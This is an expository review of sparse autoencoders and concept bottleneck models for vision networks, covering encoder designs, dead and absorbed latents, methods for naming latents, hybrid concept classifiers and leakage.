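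SAE designs differ mainly in how they decide which latents stay on. Suppose that the encoder in the two-dimensional example simply measures how far the activation extends along each direction. This gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, all positive, and the result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Latents that remain | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | (2.4, 3.2) |
| ReLU with $b_{\text{enc}} = -1.8$ | 0, 0, 0.2 | (0.12, 0.16) |
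| JumpReLU with threshold 1.8 | 0, 0, 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| TopK with $k = 1$ | 0, 0, 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| TopK with $k = 2$ | 0, 1.6, 2.0 | (1.2, 3.2) |
| Matching pursuit | 0, 0, 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) |

Training would adjust the encoder and the dictionary to avoid the worst of these errors, but the rule affects which dictionaries work well.

Sparse autoencoders originally used ReLU with an L1 penalty, which makes latents too weak. Suppose only the third latent is on, and a strength of 2 would reconstruct the activation exactly. At strength $s$, the loss is $(2 - s)^2 + \lambda s$, which is lowest at $s = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the latent's strength is therefore 1.8 instead of 2. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that this shrinkage can hide subtle concepts.

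TopK removes the L1 penalty and keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation, so no penalty pushes their values toward zero. But every picture gets the same number of latents, whether it shows an empty sky or a crowded street. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so the street can use more latents than the sky as long as the average is $k$. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The number of active latents can therefore vary here too, and whether a latent is active doesn't depend on the others. JumpReLU's penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths, and because a count changes in jumps, training needs an approximate gradient.

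More accurate reconstruction does not necessarily make the latents easier to understand. Shi and colleagues report a blinded comparison of L1 SAEs with gated SAEs, an earlier design that separates the decision to switch a latent on from the estimate of its strength. At many of the locations tested in language models, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for equally accurate reconstruction, but people found the two kinds of latent about equally interpretable.

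TopK also leaves the losing latents unconstrained. With $k = 1$, the latent at 1.6 has no effect on the reconstruction, so training has no reason to lower it. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, add a penalty on the values before the selection, in one of two forms:

- The off-support penalty adds up the values that TopK did not select, here $1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8$. It pushes each latent to respond strongly to the images for which it is among the top $k$ and hardly at all to others.
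- The ratio penalty divides the sum of the values by the square root of the sum of their squares, here $4.8 / 2.83 = 1.70$. The square of this ratio, 2.9, is roughly the number of latents in play. Doubling every value leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty doesn't cause shrinkage.

Neither penalty applies to a latent that TopK selected for no image in the batch, because lowering its activation further could switch it off permanently. In tests with three backbones, both penalties made the images that a latent responds to more similar to one another in almost every setting, without hurting reconstruction. The off-support penalty tended to reduce the number of latents that never switch on, while the ratio penalty tended to increase it.

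Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are meant to learn general and specific concepts together. One version divides the dictionary into nested sets of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own, so the smallest set can't depend on the specialised latents in the larger ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues instead nest the number of active latents. Their loss sums the reconstruction errors from keeping only the top $k$ latents, for each $k$ that is a power of two, so the strongest few must already roughly reconstruct the activation.

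On ImageNet, one Matryoshka SAE left 0.7% of the variance in CLIP's activations unexplained, compared with 17.2% for a TopK SAE with $k = 64$. But a TopK SAE with $k = 256$ came close, at 1.1%. The Matryoshka SAE also had about 17% of its latents active on a typical image. Even in the smallest dictionary in the study, that would be about 700 latents, far too many for a person to read.

Matching pursuit, used in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), handles overlapping directions by picking the one that best matches the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating the search on what is left. In the example, nothing is left after $d_3$, so $d_2$ stays off. TopK with $k = 2$ selects both because it compares each direction with the whole activation. Encoders that choose all their latents in one pass are reliable only when the directions are nearly perpendicular.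 Costa and colleagues found that SAEs with such encoders tend to learn nearly perpendicular directions, even though real concepts often overlap. On handwritten digits, their matching-pursuit SAE first chose directions that looked like whole digits, then added pen strokes to refine them.

Archetypal SAEs are designed to make the dictionary vary less between training runs. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 activations four times, changing only the random seed, and found the best match between the directions from different runs. The matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The researchers interpreted a value around 0.5 to mean that half of the concepts reappear and half are new, but it could equally mean that most directions partly changed. Their archetypal SAE requires each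 direction to be a weighted average of 32,000 cluster centres of real activations. A relaxed version that allows small deviations raised the similarity to 0.93 with almost the same reconstruction quality.

However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that all the archetypal runs started from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training began. When they gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same start, on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, the final dictionaries differed even less than the archetypal ones. The average distance was 0.07, compared with 0.24 for archetypal SAEs and 0.43 for TopK SAEs with random starts. In a small language model, archetypal SAEs with random starts converged at about half the rate of ordinary ones. The vision test covered only one class and one group of settings, but it undermines the idea that agreement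 between archetypal runs shows the concepts are real. The constraint may still help keep directions close to real data.

### Whole images or patches

Vision transformers, the type of network behind most CLIP and DINOv2 models, cut the image into square patches and compute an activation for each. A common version of CLIP uses a 14 by 14 grid of patches, plus one activation, the CLS token, that summarises the whole image. An SAE can learn from the patch activations or from the CLS token.

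Whole-image activations mostly yield latents for scenes and main objects, while patch activations yield latents for finer concepts, such as parts and textures, and show where each concept is in the image. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024), for instance, overlays a mask on the image to show which patches activate a latent. Training on patches takes more compute because each image supplies 196 activations instead of one.

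The choice matters most for small concepts, since an SAE cannot recover what the whole-image activation has already lost. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured this loss without using SAEs. They added tiny marks and blurred spots to chest X-rays, then trained linear classifiers to detect the changes from the activations of five vision transformers. With the whole-image activation, the classifiers ranked an altered X-ray above a clean one 50.0% to 52.4% of the time, which is practically chance. With only the patches that contained the change, they ranked the altered X-ray higher almost every time. For the small blurred spots, averaging all the patches was no better than using the whole-image activation.

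Real lesions gave a milder version of the same result. Calcifications typically covered 0.07% of the image, and classification from the whole-image activation was often worse for small lesions than for large ones of the same kind. Classification from patches inside boxes drawn by radiologists worked well for every model and lesion type. A patch SAE scores every patch, so it doesn't need the boxes, but Muthyala and colleagues did not test whether its latents would respond to such small lesions.

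A patch SAE can also lose a small concept when the patch scores are combined into one score for the image. If a latent has strength 4 on one of 196 patches and 0 on the rest, the average is 0.02 and the maximum is 4. Chiaburu and colleagues use the maximum, which preserves small concepts but also lets a single stray patch determine the score.

According to *Beyond Semantics* (2026), some patches have exceptionally large activations that seem to hold information about the whole image rather than just their own patch. *CFM* (2026) therefore smooths CLIP's patch activations across similar-looking regions before training a Matryoshka SAE on them. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) train one SAE on whole images and another on patches. They then learn sparse, non-negative weights that approximate each whole-image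 latent from a few patch latents, so an explanation can trace "street" back to cars and a crosswalk.

### Dead, split, absorbed and merged concepts

Dead latents, which never activate, waste part of the dictionary and can be numerous. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) ran two publicly released CLIP SAEs on 1.2 million ImageNet images and found only 45% of the latents active in one and 41% in the other, even though one of the SAEs was trained on ImageNet.

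The causes of dead latents are less clear. Jacquier and colleagues attribute them to the L1 penalty, but Zaigrajew and colleagues found none in their L1 SAEs and about 300 in each of two TopK SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents can die in very large TopK SAEs for language models, and that better starting weights and the auxiliary loss together reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents.

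Feature splitting divides one concept among several latents. A small dictionary might have a single latent for beaks, while a larger one has separate latents for hooked, long and short beaks and none for beaks in general. Splitting can be an improvement. Fel and colleagues cite as an advantage of their relaxed archetypal SAE that it separates rabbits' ears, faces and paws more clearly than a TopK SAE does. But in the experiment with two clouds of points, splitting lowered the loss even though there were no finer concepts to find, so more latents are not evidence of more concepts.

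Feature absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption*, which introduced the problem in 2024, studied language models, but the same argument applies to images. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "bird" and $w_2$, perpendicular to it, the direction for "woodpecker", which only occurs together with "bird". A dictionary with these two directions reconstructs a woodpecker's activation, $w_1 + w_2$, with both latents at 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. If $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ replaces the woodpecker direction, that latent alone can reconstruct the activation with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, provided the encoder switches the bird latent off for woodpeckers. Other birds still activate the bird latent. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the second, whose bird latent stays off for woodpeckers.

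The images that activate that latent most strongly all show birds, so anyone inspecting it would reasonably name it "bird". The name is misleading only when the latent scores zero, because the picture may still contain a bird. In one language model, a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", which had its own latent. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more of this absorption. Shi and colleagues report that the Matryoshka SAE, which uses nested dictionaries, cut the absorption rate on this spelling task from 0.49 to 0.05. It did no better than other designs on board-game models with known features.

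SAEs can also merge concepts that tend to occur together. The L1 penalty encourages this even in a large dictionary, as when $d_3$ replaced "yellow" and "striped". A dictionary with too few latents also merges them, because one shared latent then gives the smallest reconstruction error. The white patch and surrounding net of a dermatofibroma could easily end up as one latent, especially because ISIC 2018 has few images of that class. Shi and colleagues add that a merged latent may be correct if the backbone stores the two concepts as one. We cannot tell from the SAE's reconstruction error whether it does.

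### Do the latents form a hierarchy?

Splitting and absorption both disturb the relation between general and specific concepts. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested that relation in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, using six kinds of SAE trained on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of Google's Gemma-4. For most of the SAEs, they built a hierarchy after training, using 500,000 images. They placed one latent above another if the first was usually active whenever the second was, so "tennis" would go above "tennis racket".

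They then used another 500,000 images to check whether the hierarchy made sense. A child latent should respond to a narrower range of images than its parent, and latents under the same parent should resemble each other. The parent should be active whenever a child is, usually at least as strongly, and their activations should rise together.

An ordinary TopK SAE on CLIP did fairly well on the checks on meaning, and about a third of its latents were part of the hierarchy. Nearly all the hierarchies had only two levels, except in the Matryoshka SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues, which had 1,147 latents at depth three or more. TopK had 80, and the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries had two. One design fixes the hierarchy in advance, with 16 children for each parent. Its parents and children were reliably active together, but the children were often more general than their parents or had no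 clear meaning.

The matching-pursuit SAE produced no hierarchy on CLIP. This doesn't contradict the digits and pen strokes that Costa and colleagues found, because Grandien and colleagues' method can only find hierarchies among latents that are active together. Matching pursuit subtracts the general pattern before it searches for details, so related latents are seldom active at the same time.

Absorption was the main problem throughout. It also occurred in a form that Grandien and colleagues call soft, in which the parent stays on but weakens as the child strengthens. A clear picture of a woodpecker could therefore get a lower "bird" score than a blurry one. The Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but were still prone to soft absorption, so a low score for a general concept is weak evidence that the concept is faint or missing.

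Some of the groupings reflect CLIP's training on text. In one hierarchy, a latent for "pool" sits above swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which share a word but look quite different. Another hierarchy sensibly divides chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, but also places angels among the birds, probably because of their wings and feathers. Such groupings may accurately describe how CLIP organises pictures even when they describe the pictures poorly.

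All the scores are automatic, and Grandien and colleagues caution that they don't fully capture whether people find a hierarchy meaningful. Because the results were similar across the three backbones, they blame the way SAEs are trained. They suggest that an SAE with more active latents and consistent parents could be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure.

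## How discovered concepts are named and built into a classifier

A trained SAE has thousands of latents, each with a direction and a set of images that activate it, but no name. Looking through the images by hand is impractical for a large dictionary, so most researchers use CLIP or a vision-language model to name the latents.

### The nearest word in CLIP

When the backbone is CLIP, a latent's direction $d_k$ lies in the same space as CLIP's vectors for text. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, use this to name latents without looking at any images. They take the 20,000 most frequent English words and give each latent the word $v$ that maximises

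$$\cos\big(d_k,\, T(v)\big),$$

where $T(v)$ is CLIP's vector for the word. Apart from the constant $b_{\text{pre}}$, $d_k$ is what the decoder would output if latent $k$ were the only active one. The method therefore looks for the word that best fits an image containing that concept and nothing else.

The naming method gives every latent a word from its vocabulary, even when none fits. Two latents were both named "bridge", though one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those two phrases to the vocabulary, each latent got the more precise name. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent bridge of the matching kind. A reader who saw "lisbon" in an explanation could not tell that it meant a suspension bridge.

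A low cosine similarity between a latent and its assigned word is a reason to doubt the name. In a user study, Rao and colleagues found that the top images for latents with poorer matches had less in common. A larger limitation is that the method needs activations that CLIP can compare with text, so it can't be used with DINOv2 or a network trained only on birds.

### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, get around this restriction by comparing activations instead of directions. Their method can name a unit in any vision network, and others have since applied it to SAE latents:

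1. Use CLIP to score every phrase on a list against every image in a probing set.
2. Run the same images through the network and record the unit's average activation on each.
3. Give the unit the phrase whose CLIP scores best match its activations.

This is the label-free CBM in reverse, since there the builder starts from a phrase and trains a unit to match it. Ordinary cosine similarity works poorly in step 3, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng instead choose the phrase $t$ with the highest value of

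$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[p(t \mid B)\big] - \lambda \log p(t),$$

where $B$ is the set of images that strongly activate the unit. Each image belongs to $B$ with some probability, hence the expectation. The first term favours phrases that fit those images, and the second penalises phrases that would fit almost any image.

The name a latent gets depends on both the probing images and the list of candidate names. Suppose a latent responds to birch bark, but every birch in the probing set has a woodpecker on it and no woodpeckers appear elsewhere. Then "birch" and "woodpecker" match the latent equally well. Adding a photograph of birches without woodpeckers would make "birch" the better match, but only if "birch" is on the list.

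Oikarinen and Weng measured this dependence on the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each unit's correct name is its class. With a list of 20,000 words and ImageNet images, the average similarity between the assigned and correct names was 0.53, where 1 means identical. It fell to 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words and to 0.37 with images from CIFAR-100, but rose to 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names. Hidden units have no known correct name, but for 500 chosen at random, the descriptions were a good match 65.5% of the time. The method also sometimes picks a higher-level concept than the images warrant.

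### Descriptions from example images

A vision-language model can name a latent without a list of candidate names by writing its own phrase. De Santis and colleagues show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate the latent, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. They choose five of the non-activating images at random and five because they resemble the activating ones. If the latent responds to hooked beaks, the similar images will probably include birds that differ mainly in their beaks, so "bird" would be a poor name for the latent.

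The model can still name the wrong thing in the picture. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent that seems to respond to tangled branches. Given the images that most activated this latent, the model described a bird perched among blossoms.

Their alternative is steering, which means artificially changing a latent's strength and observing the effect on the output. They feed a blank white image to a vision-language model, add the latent's direction to the activations of its vision encoder, and ask the model what it sees. The blank image contains no objects, such as a bird, that could influence the answer. To compare the two methods, they selected the 300 latents whose two names differed most in how well they matched the active image regions. With InternVL3, 125 of these latents got a background name from steering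 but an animal name from top images with a heat map. When the researchers instead hid everything outside the active patches, the number fell to 19. Because the 300 latents were selected for their large differences, the share among all latents is probably much lower.

Overall, steering alone did worse than heat-mapped images, and combining the two did best. Ferrando and colleagues had an image generator draw each description, then checked how often the latent responded more strongly to the drawing than to a random ImageNet photograph. For the model Gemma 3, names from heat-mapped images passed 79.1% of the time, names from steering 67.5%, and names from the combination 83.8%. However, the test can miss the error that steering avoids, because a drawing of a bird on a branch also contains a branch.

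A name based on top images describes what activates a latent, while a name based on steering describes how the latent's direction affects a downstream language model, so the two names may not agree.

All these names are guesses from limited evidence. The images that activate a latent most strongly also can't reveal feature absorption, because they don't show where the latent fails to respond. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) proposes a stronger test, which is to change the named attribute in a picture and check whether the latent responds as expected.

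### DN-CBM: using the latents directly

Rao and colleagues build their classifier, DN-CBM (for "discover-then-name"), on the assumption that the names are good enough:

1. Train an SAE with an L1 penalty on CLIP's whole-image activations for CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images. The captions play no part.
2. Name each latent with the nearest of the 20,000 words.
3. Freeze the encoder and use its latents as the concept scores for a new dataset.
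4. Train a sparse linear classifier from these scores to the classes.

Only the last step involves the new task. Rao and colleagues used the same latents and names for ImageNet, Places365, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With one version of CLIP, DN-CBM reached 79.5% on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier on the raw activations. On Places365 both reached 55.1%.

Many of the explanations make sense. For two photographs of junkyards, the most important concept was "corrosion", followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other, and each photograph did contain the vehicle named. The explanation for one photograph also included "toaster", which Rao and colleagues attribute to the corroded surface. They may be right, but the latent could just as well represent rusty metal and be misnamed.

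They also tested whether the names were accurate enough to help correct a model. Their training pictures always showed landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so a classifier could succeed by using the background. On test pictures that mixed birds and backgrounds, DN-CBM classified 82.8% correctly. Removing every concept unrelated to birds raised its overall accuracy to 89.4%, and its accuracy for waterbirds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Removing the bird concepts instead lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%. The names were therefore accurate enough to separate birds from scenery, though this is much easier than distinguishing details such as hooked and straight beaks.

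The general vocabulary works poorly on specialised images. In one example from De Santis and colleagues, DN-CBM misclassified a great grey shrike as a flycatcher based on the concepts "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". In another, it classified a melanoma correctly, but based on "magnesium" and "ted". These are individual examples from the developers of a competing method. Still, a list of common single words probably could not have supplied "blue-white veil", and Rao and colleagues themselves suggest a larger SAE for fine-grained classes.

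### M-CBM: using the latents to find concepts

De Santis and colleagues start from a network already trained for the task. Their Mechanistic CBM, or M-CBM, uses the SAE to discover what the network has learned, then trains a separate concept layer:

1. Train an SAE with an L1 penalty on the backbone's activations for the task's own training images.
2. Delete latents that are rarely or never active.
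3. Have GPT-4.1 name each remaining latent from the ten activating and ten non-activating images. Reject class names, and merge concepts whose names mean nearly the same.
4. For each concept, select up to 500 images that strongly activate the latent and an equal number that do not activate it. Ask GPT-4.1 whether the named concept is present in each.
5. Train a new concept layer on the frozen backbone to predict these labels, ignoring every combination of image and concept that has no label.
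6. Train a sparse linear classifier from the concept scores to the classes.

To decide how many latents to delete in step 2, they feed the rebuilt activation $\hat{a}$ to the original network's last layer and calculate

$$1 - \frac{L(\hat{a}) - L(a)}{L(0) - L(a)},$$

where $L$ is the classification loss. The result is 1 if the rebuilt activation works as well as the original and 0 if it works no better than a vector of zeros. They delete the rarest latents as long as this value drops by no more than about 0.01. After pruning, it was 0.89 for CUB, 0.99 for ISIC 2018 and 0.98 for ImageNet.

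The SAE dictionaries are small, with four latents per entry of the activation for ImageNet, one for CUB, and 0.25 for ISIC 2018. De Santis and colleagues kept them small because every latent costs money to name and label, but a smaller dictionary increases the risk that one latent merges several concepts. They found no single combination of settings that worked for all three datasets, and they inspected some of the latents by hand before continuing.

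Step 6 adjusts the sparsity penalty to reach a chosen Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC). This is the average number of concepts needed to account for 95% of the total contributions to a class score, counting negative contributions as positive. At an NCC of 5, an average of five concepts account for 95% of this total.

De Santis and colleagues include steps 4 and 5, rather than using the latents directly as DN-CBM does, because a latent's name is "only a hypothesis" and hard to check. If GPT-4.1 calls a latent "hooked beak" when the latent responds to dark heads, a bottleneck made of latents would show users the wrong word. In M-CBM, GPT-4.1 looks for hooked beaks in the selected images, and a new unit learns from those labels. The mistaken name does less harm because the unit is trained to match the name instead of the latent. The drawback is a looser connection to the original network,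 which may never have used hooked beaks.

M-CBM depends on the quality of its training labels. GPT-4.1 labels the images in grids of 25, using the 25 images that activate the latent most as a reference grid. De Santis and colleagues tested this procedure on 293 CUB attributes, with example images of each attribute as the reference grid. GPT-4.1's labels matched the human labels 69.5% of the time, compared with 65.9% without a reference grid. Showing the images one at a time raised agreement to 74.0%. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in CUB's labels, but at these rates many of M-CBM's training labels are probably wrong.

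The reference images could also mislead GPT-4.1 if the latent mixes two concepts. To check this, De Santis and colleagues replaced five of the 25 reference images with images of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the intended attribute as present in 23.2% of the images that showed only the other attribute, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negative images. The difference was not statistically significant, which suggests that GPT-4.1 relies mainly on the name. But each grid contained only one image that showed just the other attribute, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

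Naming a concept costs about $0.02. Labelling it costs about $0.14 and takes around two minutes. The total is roughly $45 for CUB, $12 for ISIC 2018 and $420 for ImageNet. Labelling single images instead of grids would raise the ImageNet labelling bill from $370 to $9,250. The SAE keeps the cost down by preselecting about 1,000 images per concept. By comparison, De Santis and colleagues estimate that running VLG-CBM's object detector on every ImageNet image for every concept would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

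A weaker vision-language model makes the whole pipeline worse. When the openly available InternVL3.5 replaced GPT-4.1, the names became more generic, so more of them merged, and the ImageNet model had 1,768 concepts instead of 2,648. Its accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. Since InternVL3.5 supplied both the names and the labels, the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered more. High accuracy also doesn't prove that the names are right, since M-CBMs trained on random words do far better than chance.

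### CB-SAE: adding the concepts that are missing

DN-CBM and M-CBM are limited to whichever concepts the SAE discovers. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, distinguishes naming a given latent from the reverse task of finding latents for a chosen concept. A dermatologist who wants a score for "blue-white veil" faces the second task, and the SAE may have no suitable latent.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, examined how often this happens in an SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet. They scored each latent's interpretability by how strongly it matched its CLIP-Dissect name. To score its steerability, they set the latent to a high value on a blank image, asked the vision-language model LLaVA for a one-word description, and measured how close that word was to the name.

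| | Below-average steerability | Above-average steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Below-average interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Above-average interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that most latents are of little use for explanation or control. But the cut-offs are averages, so a large share of latents was bound to fall below each. When they instead compared steerability with that of CLIP's original units, 29.1% of the latents passed both tests. In the table, 18.8% of latents are above average on both interpretability and steerability, compared with the 17.0% expected if the two were unrelated, so a latent with a clear meaning is only slightly more likely than others to be good for steering. Some of the failures may also be naming errors, because a latent that steers LLaVA perfectly towards "branch" gets a low score if CLIP-Dissect has named it "bird".

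To find missing concepts, Kulkarni and colleagues counted how many phrases on different lists CLIP-Dissect had assigned to at least one latent. It used 96.3% of the 1,197 concepts from *Network Dissection*, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of the phrases on two longer lists made for ImageNet. They therefore report that 27% to 45% of the ImageNet concepts are absent. This probably overstates the gap, because each latent gets only one name and a phrase can go unused when a near-synonym fits slightly better. The 96.3% figure is also unsurprising, since CLIP-Dissect had 65,536 latents to name from a list of only 1,197 concepts.

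Their remedy, the concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder (CB-SAE), replaces the worst latents with supervised concepts:

1. Add the two scores for each latent, keep the best 30,000 latents and delete the rest.
2. Take a list of wanted concepts and remove those that the remaining latents already cover.
3. Add one new unit for each concept still on the list, about 2,200 in the main experiment.
4. Train the new units while the old latents stay frozen. The units must imitate CLIP's scores for their phrases and help to rebuild the activation. When the rebuilt activation goes through the concept encoder again, the concept scores should still match CLIP's.

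The last requirement is meant to make steering work, since a concept that somebody adds to the activation should then be detectable in it.

Kulkarni and colleagues report average relative gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability over the original SAE, across two versions of LLaVA and the image generator UnCLIP. The steerability figure appears to contain an arithmetic error. For the LLaVA version that uses DINOv2, the two steerability scores rose from 0.179 to 0.192 and from 0.177 to 0.189, an average gain of 7.0%, but the paper reports 14.0%. With the corrected value, the overall gain in steerability is 12.2%.

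Most of the improvement comes from deleting latents. In the main LLaVA experiment, the average CLIP-Dissect score was 0.154 for the original SAE, 0.238 for the latents that survived pruning and 0.244 for the complete CB-SAE. One of the steerability scores was 0.198, 0.263 and 0.261 respectively. Deleting the lowest scorers raises an average, and the researchers used CLIP-Dissect for both pruning and evaluation, though they evaluated with a larger CLIP model. A separate measure of whether each latent responds to a single concept rose much less, from 0.517 to 0.556.

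The new units are the more useful part for someone who needs a particular concept. Their average CLIP-Dissect score was 0.323, higher than the surviving latents' score, although they were somewhat worse for steering. Adding them also made up for nearly all the information lost through pruning. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy was 73.8% with the rebuilt activations, compared with 74.1% with the original SAE. But the units are trained on CLIP's scores, so they share its weakness on specialist terms.

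Kulkarni and colleagues did not test CB-SAE in an image classifier, and their steering results may not carry over to one. Across the 1,329 concepts shared by the LLaVA and UnCLIP versions, the steerability scores had a correlation of only 0.06. A concept that steers one model well is therefore hardly more likely than any other to steer the other model well.

### Other hybrids

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also combines chosen concepts with discovered ones, but adds information about location. A vision-language model labels whether each concept is present in an image, and a segmentation model outlines it. One part of the autoencoder learns to predict each concept's presence and outline from the backbone's activations, and to rebuild the activations from these predictions. A second part, with 36 unsupervised "free tokens", then learns to rebuild what the first part leaves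 out.

Ding and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, using only facial concepts. If those concepts carry no information about the background, the supervised part should rebuild the face better than its surroundings. In three early layers of a network, the error for the background was 1.40 to 1.47 times the error for the face. For a concept embedding model, which had no outlines to learn from, the ratio was about 1. They left out deeper layers because activations there no longer distinguish locations in the image, so the result doesn't cover the layers closest to the classifier's decision.

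Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use an SAE only to suggest phrases. A vision-language model describes the images that most activate each latent of a CLIP SAE, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts and scores them. Gong and colleagues then pick phrases one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the reconstruction of the image activations from CLIP's text vectors. For a new image, they approximate the activation as

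$$a \approx \sum_j w_j\, T(c_j),$$

with only a few non-zero weights $w_j$, which serve as the concept scores. They discard the remainder, so the classifier cannot use anything that the phrases fail to express. Over 11 datasets, the average accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on the full activations.

The filter can make a model's mistakes harder to find. The language model gives low scores to phrases about the background because these could be shortcuts. If CLIP's activations separate waterbirds from landbirds by the water, the filter removes the phrase that would have shown this.

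## Theory: why high accuracy does not show that concepts are meaningful

A concept bottleneck model can identify bird species almost as well as an ordinary network without having learned meaningful concepts, because its final layer uses only the concept scores, not their names. If the score for "yellow belly" also varies with the species for other reasons, the final layer can use that variation to improve accuracy, whether or not the score tracks yellow bellies. Hard concepts are meant to prevent this leakage. In the extreme case, the model can be accurate even when the concept names are random words.

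### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a concept score reveals about the class with what the true concept would reveal. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before anyone looks at the image. The mutual information $I(c_j; y)$ is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once somebody knows concept $j$. With $c_j$ for the true value of the concept and $\hat{c}_j$ for the model's score, the leakage from the class into the concept is

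$$\text{leakage}_j = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_j; y) - I(c_j; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Suppose there are four equally common bird species: the yellow warbler, Wilson's warbler, the northern cardinal and the American crow. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the species, so $H(y)$ is 2 bits. Only the two warblers have a yellow belly, so the true concept halves the number of candidates and provides 1 bit. If a model always gives "yellow belly" a score of 0.9 for yellow warblers, 0.7 for Wilson's warblers, 0.3 for cardinals and 0.1 for crows, the score alone identifies the species and provides 2 bits. The leakage is then $(2 - 1)/2 = 0.5$, even though every concept prediction is correct with a cut-off of 0.5.

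If a score contains less information about the class than the true concept does, the difference is negative. Parisini and colleagues attribute this to poor concept learning and count it as zero. Because the formula compares totals, a score that has lost half a bit of information about bellies and gained half a bit about something else also counts as zero. The formula also requires true concept labels, which most datasets lack.

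A second kind of leakage occurs between concepts, when the score for one concept reveals more about another than the true labels would. For example, the score for "yellow belly" might also depend on whether the bird has a black crown.

A model can predict concepts accurately even when leakage is severe. On a toy dataset of numerical tables, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that each predicted about 99% of the concepts and 99% of the classes correctly. They then gave both final layers the true concept values. One did as well as a final layer trained on true values, while the other was 30 percentage points less accurate. The less accurate model also had more leakage by their measure. Leakage from the class had a correlation of 0.72 with this loss of accuracy across a range of models for CUB, but only 0.49 for skin lesions from HAM10000, so the measure only partly predicts how a model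 responds to corrections.

One cause of leakage is an incomplete concept list. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. Training then rewards the model for storing signs of spread in the tumour grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly change the model's information about spread too.

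Weak training on the concept labels increases leakage, which is why Koh and colleagues' knee models with a low $\lambda$ responded badly to corrections. Raising $\lambda$ reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage levels off above zero. Beyond a $\lambda$ of about 10, the models learned the classes poorly or leaked more again.

In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for leakage to the training loss. They found that poorly predicted concepts leaked more than well-predicted ones in a classifier of illustrated news articles, and they report that the penalty drastically reduced leakage. But their "true" concept values were automatic similarity scores. If those scores already contained stray information about the class, the leakage formula would not count it.

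### Why random concepts can work

The final layer doesn't need meaningful concepts if it can work out the original activation from their scores. Suppose the activation is $(1.2, 1.6)$, and somebody picks two directions at random, $(1, 2)$ and $(3, -1)$, and names them "striped" and "hooked beak". The scores are

$$\text{striped} = 1.2 + 2 \times 1.6 = 4.4, \qquad \text{hooked beak} = 3 \times 1.2 - 1.6 = 2.0.$$

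The two concept scores give two equations, which are enough to find the two entries of the activation. The first entry is $(4.4 + 2 \times 2.0)/7 = 1.2$ and the second is $(3 \times 4.4 - 2.0)/7 = 1.6$. A linear layer on the concept scores can therefore compute any class score that a linear layer on the activation can, although neither concept score has anything to do with stripes or beaks.

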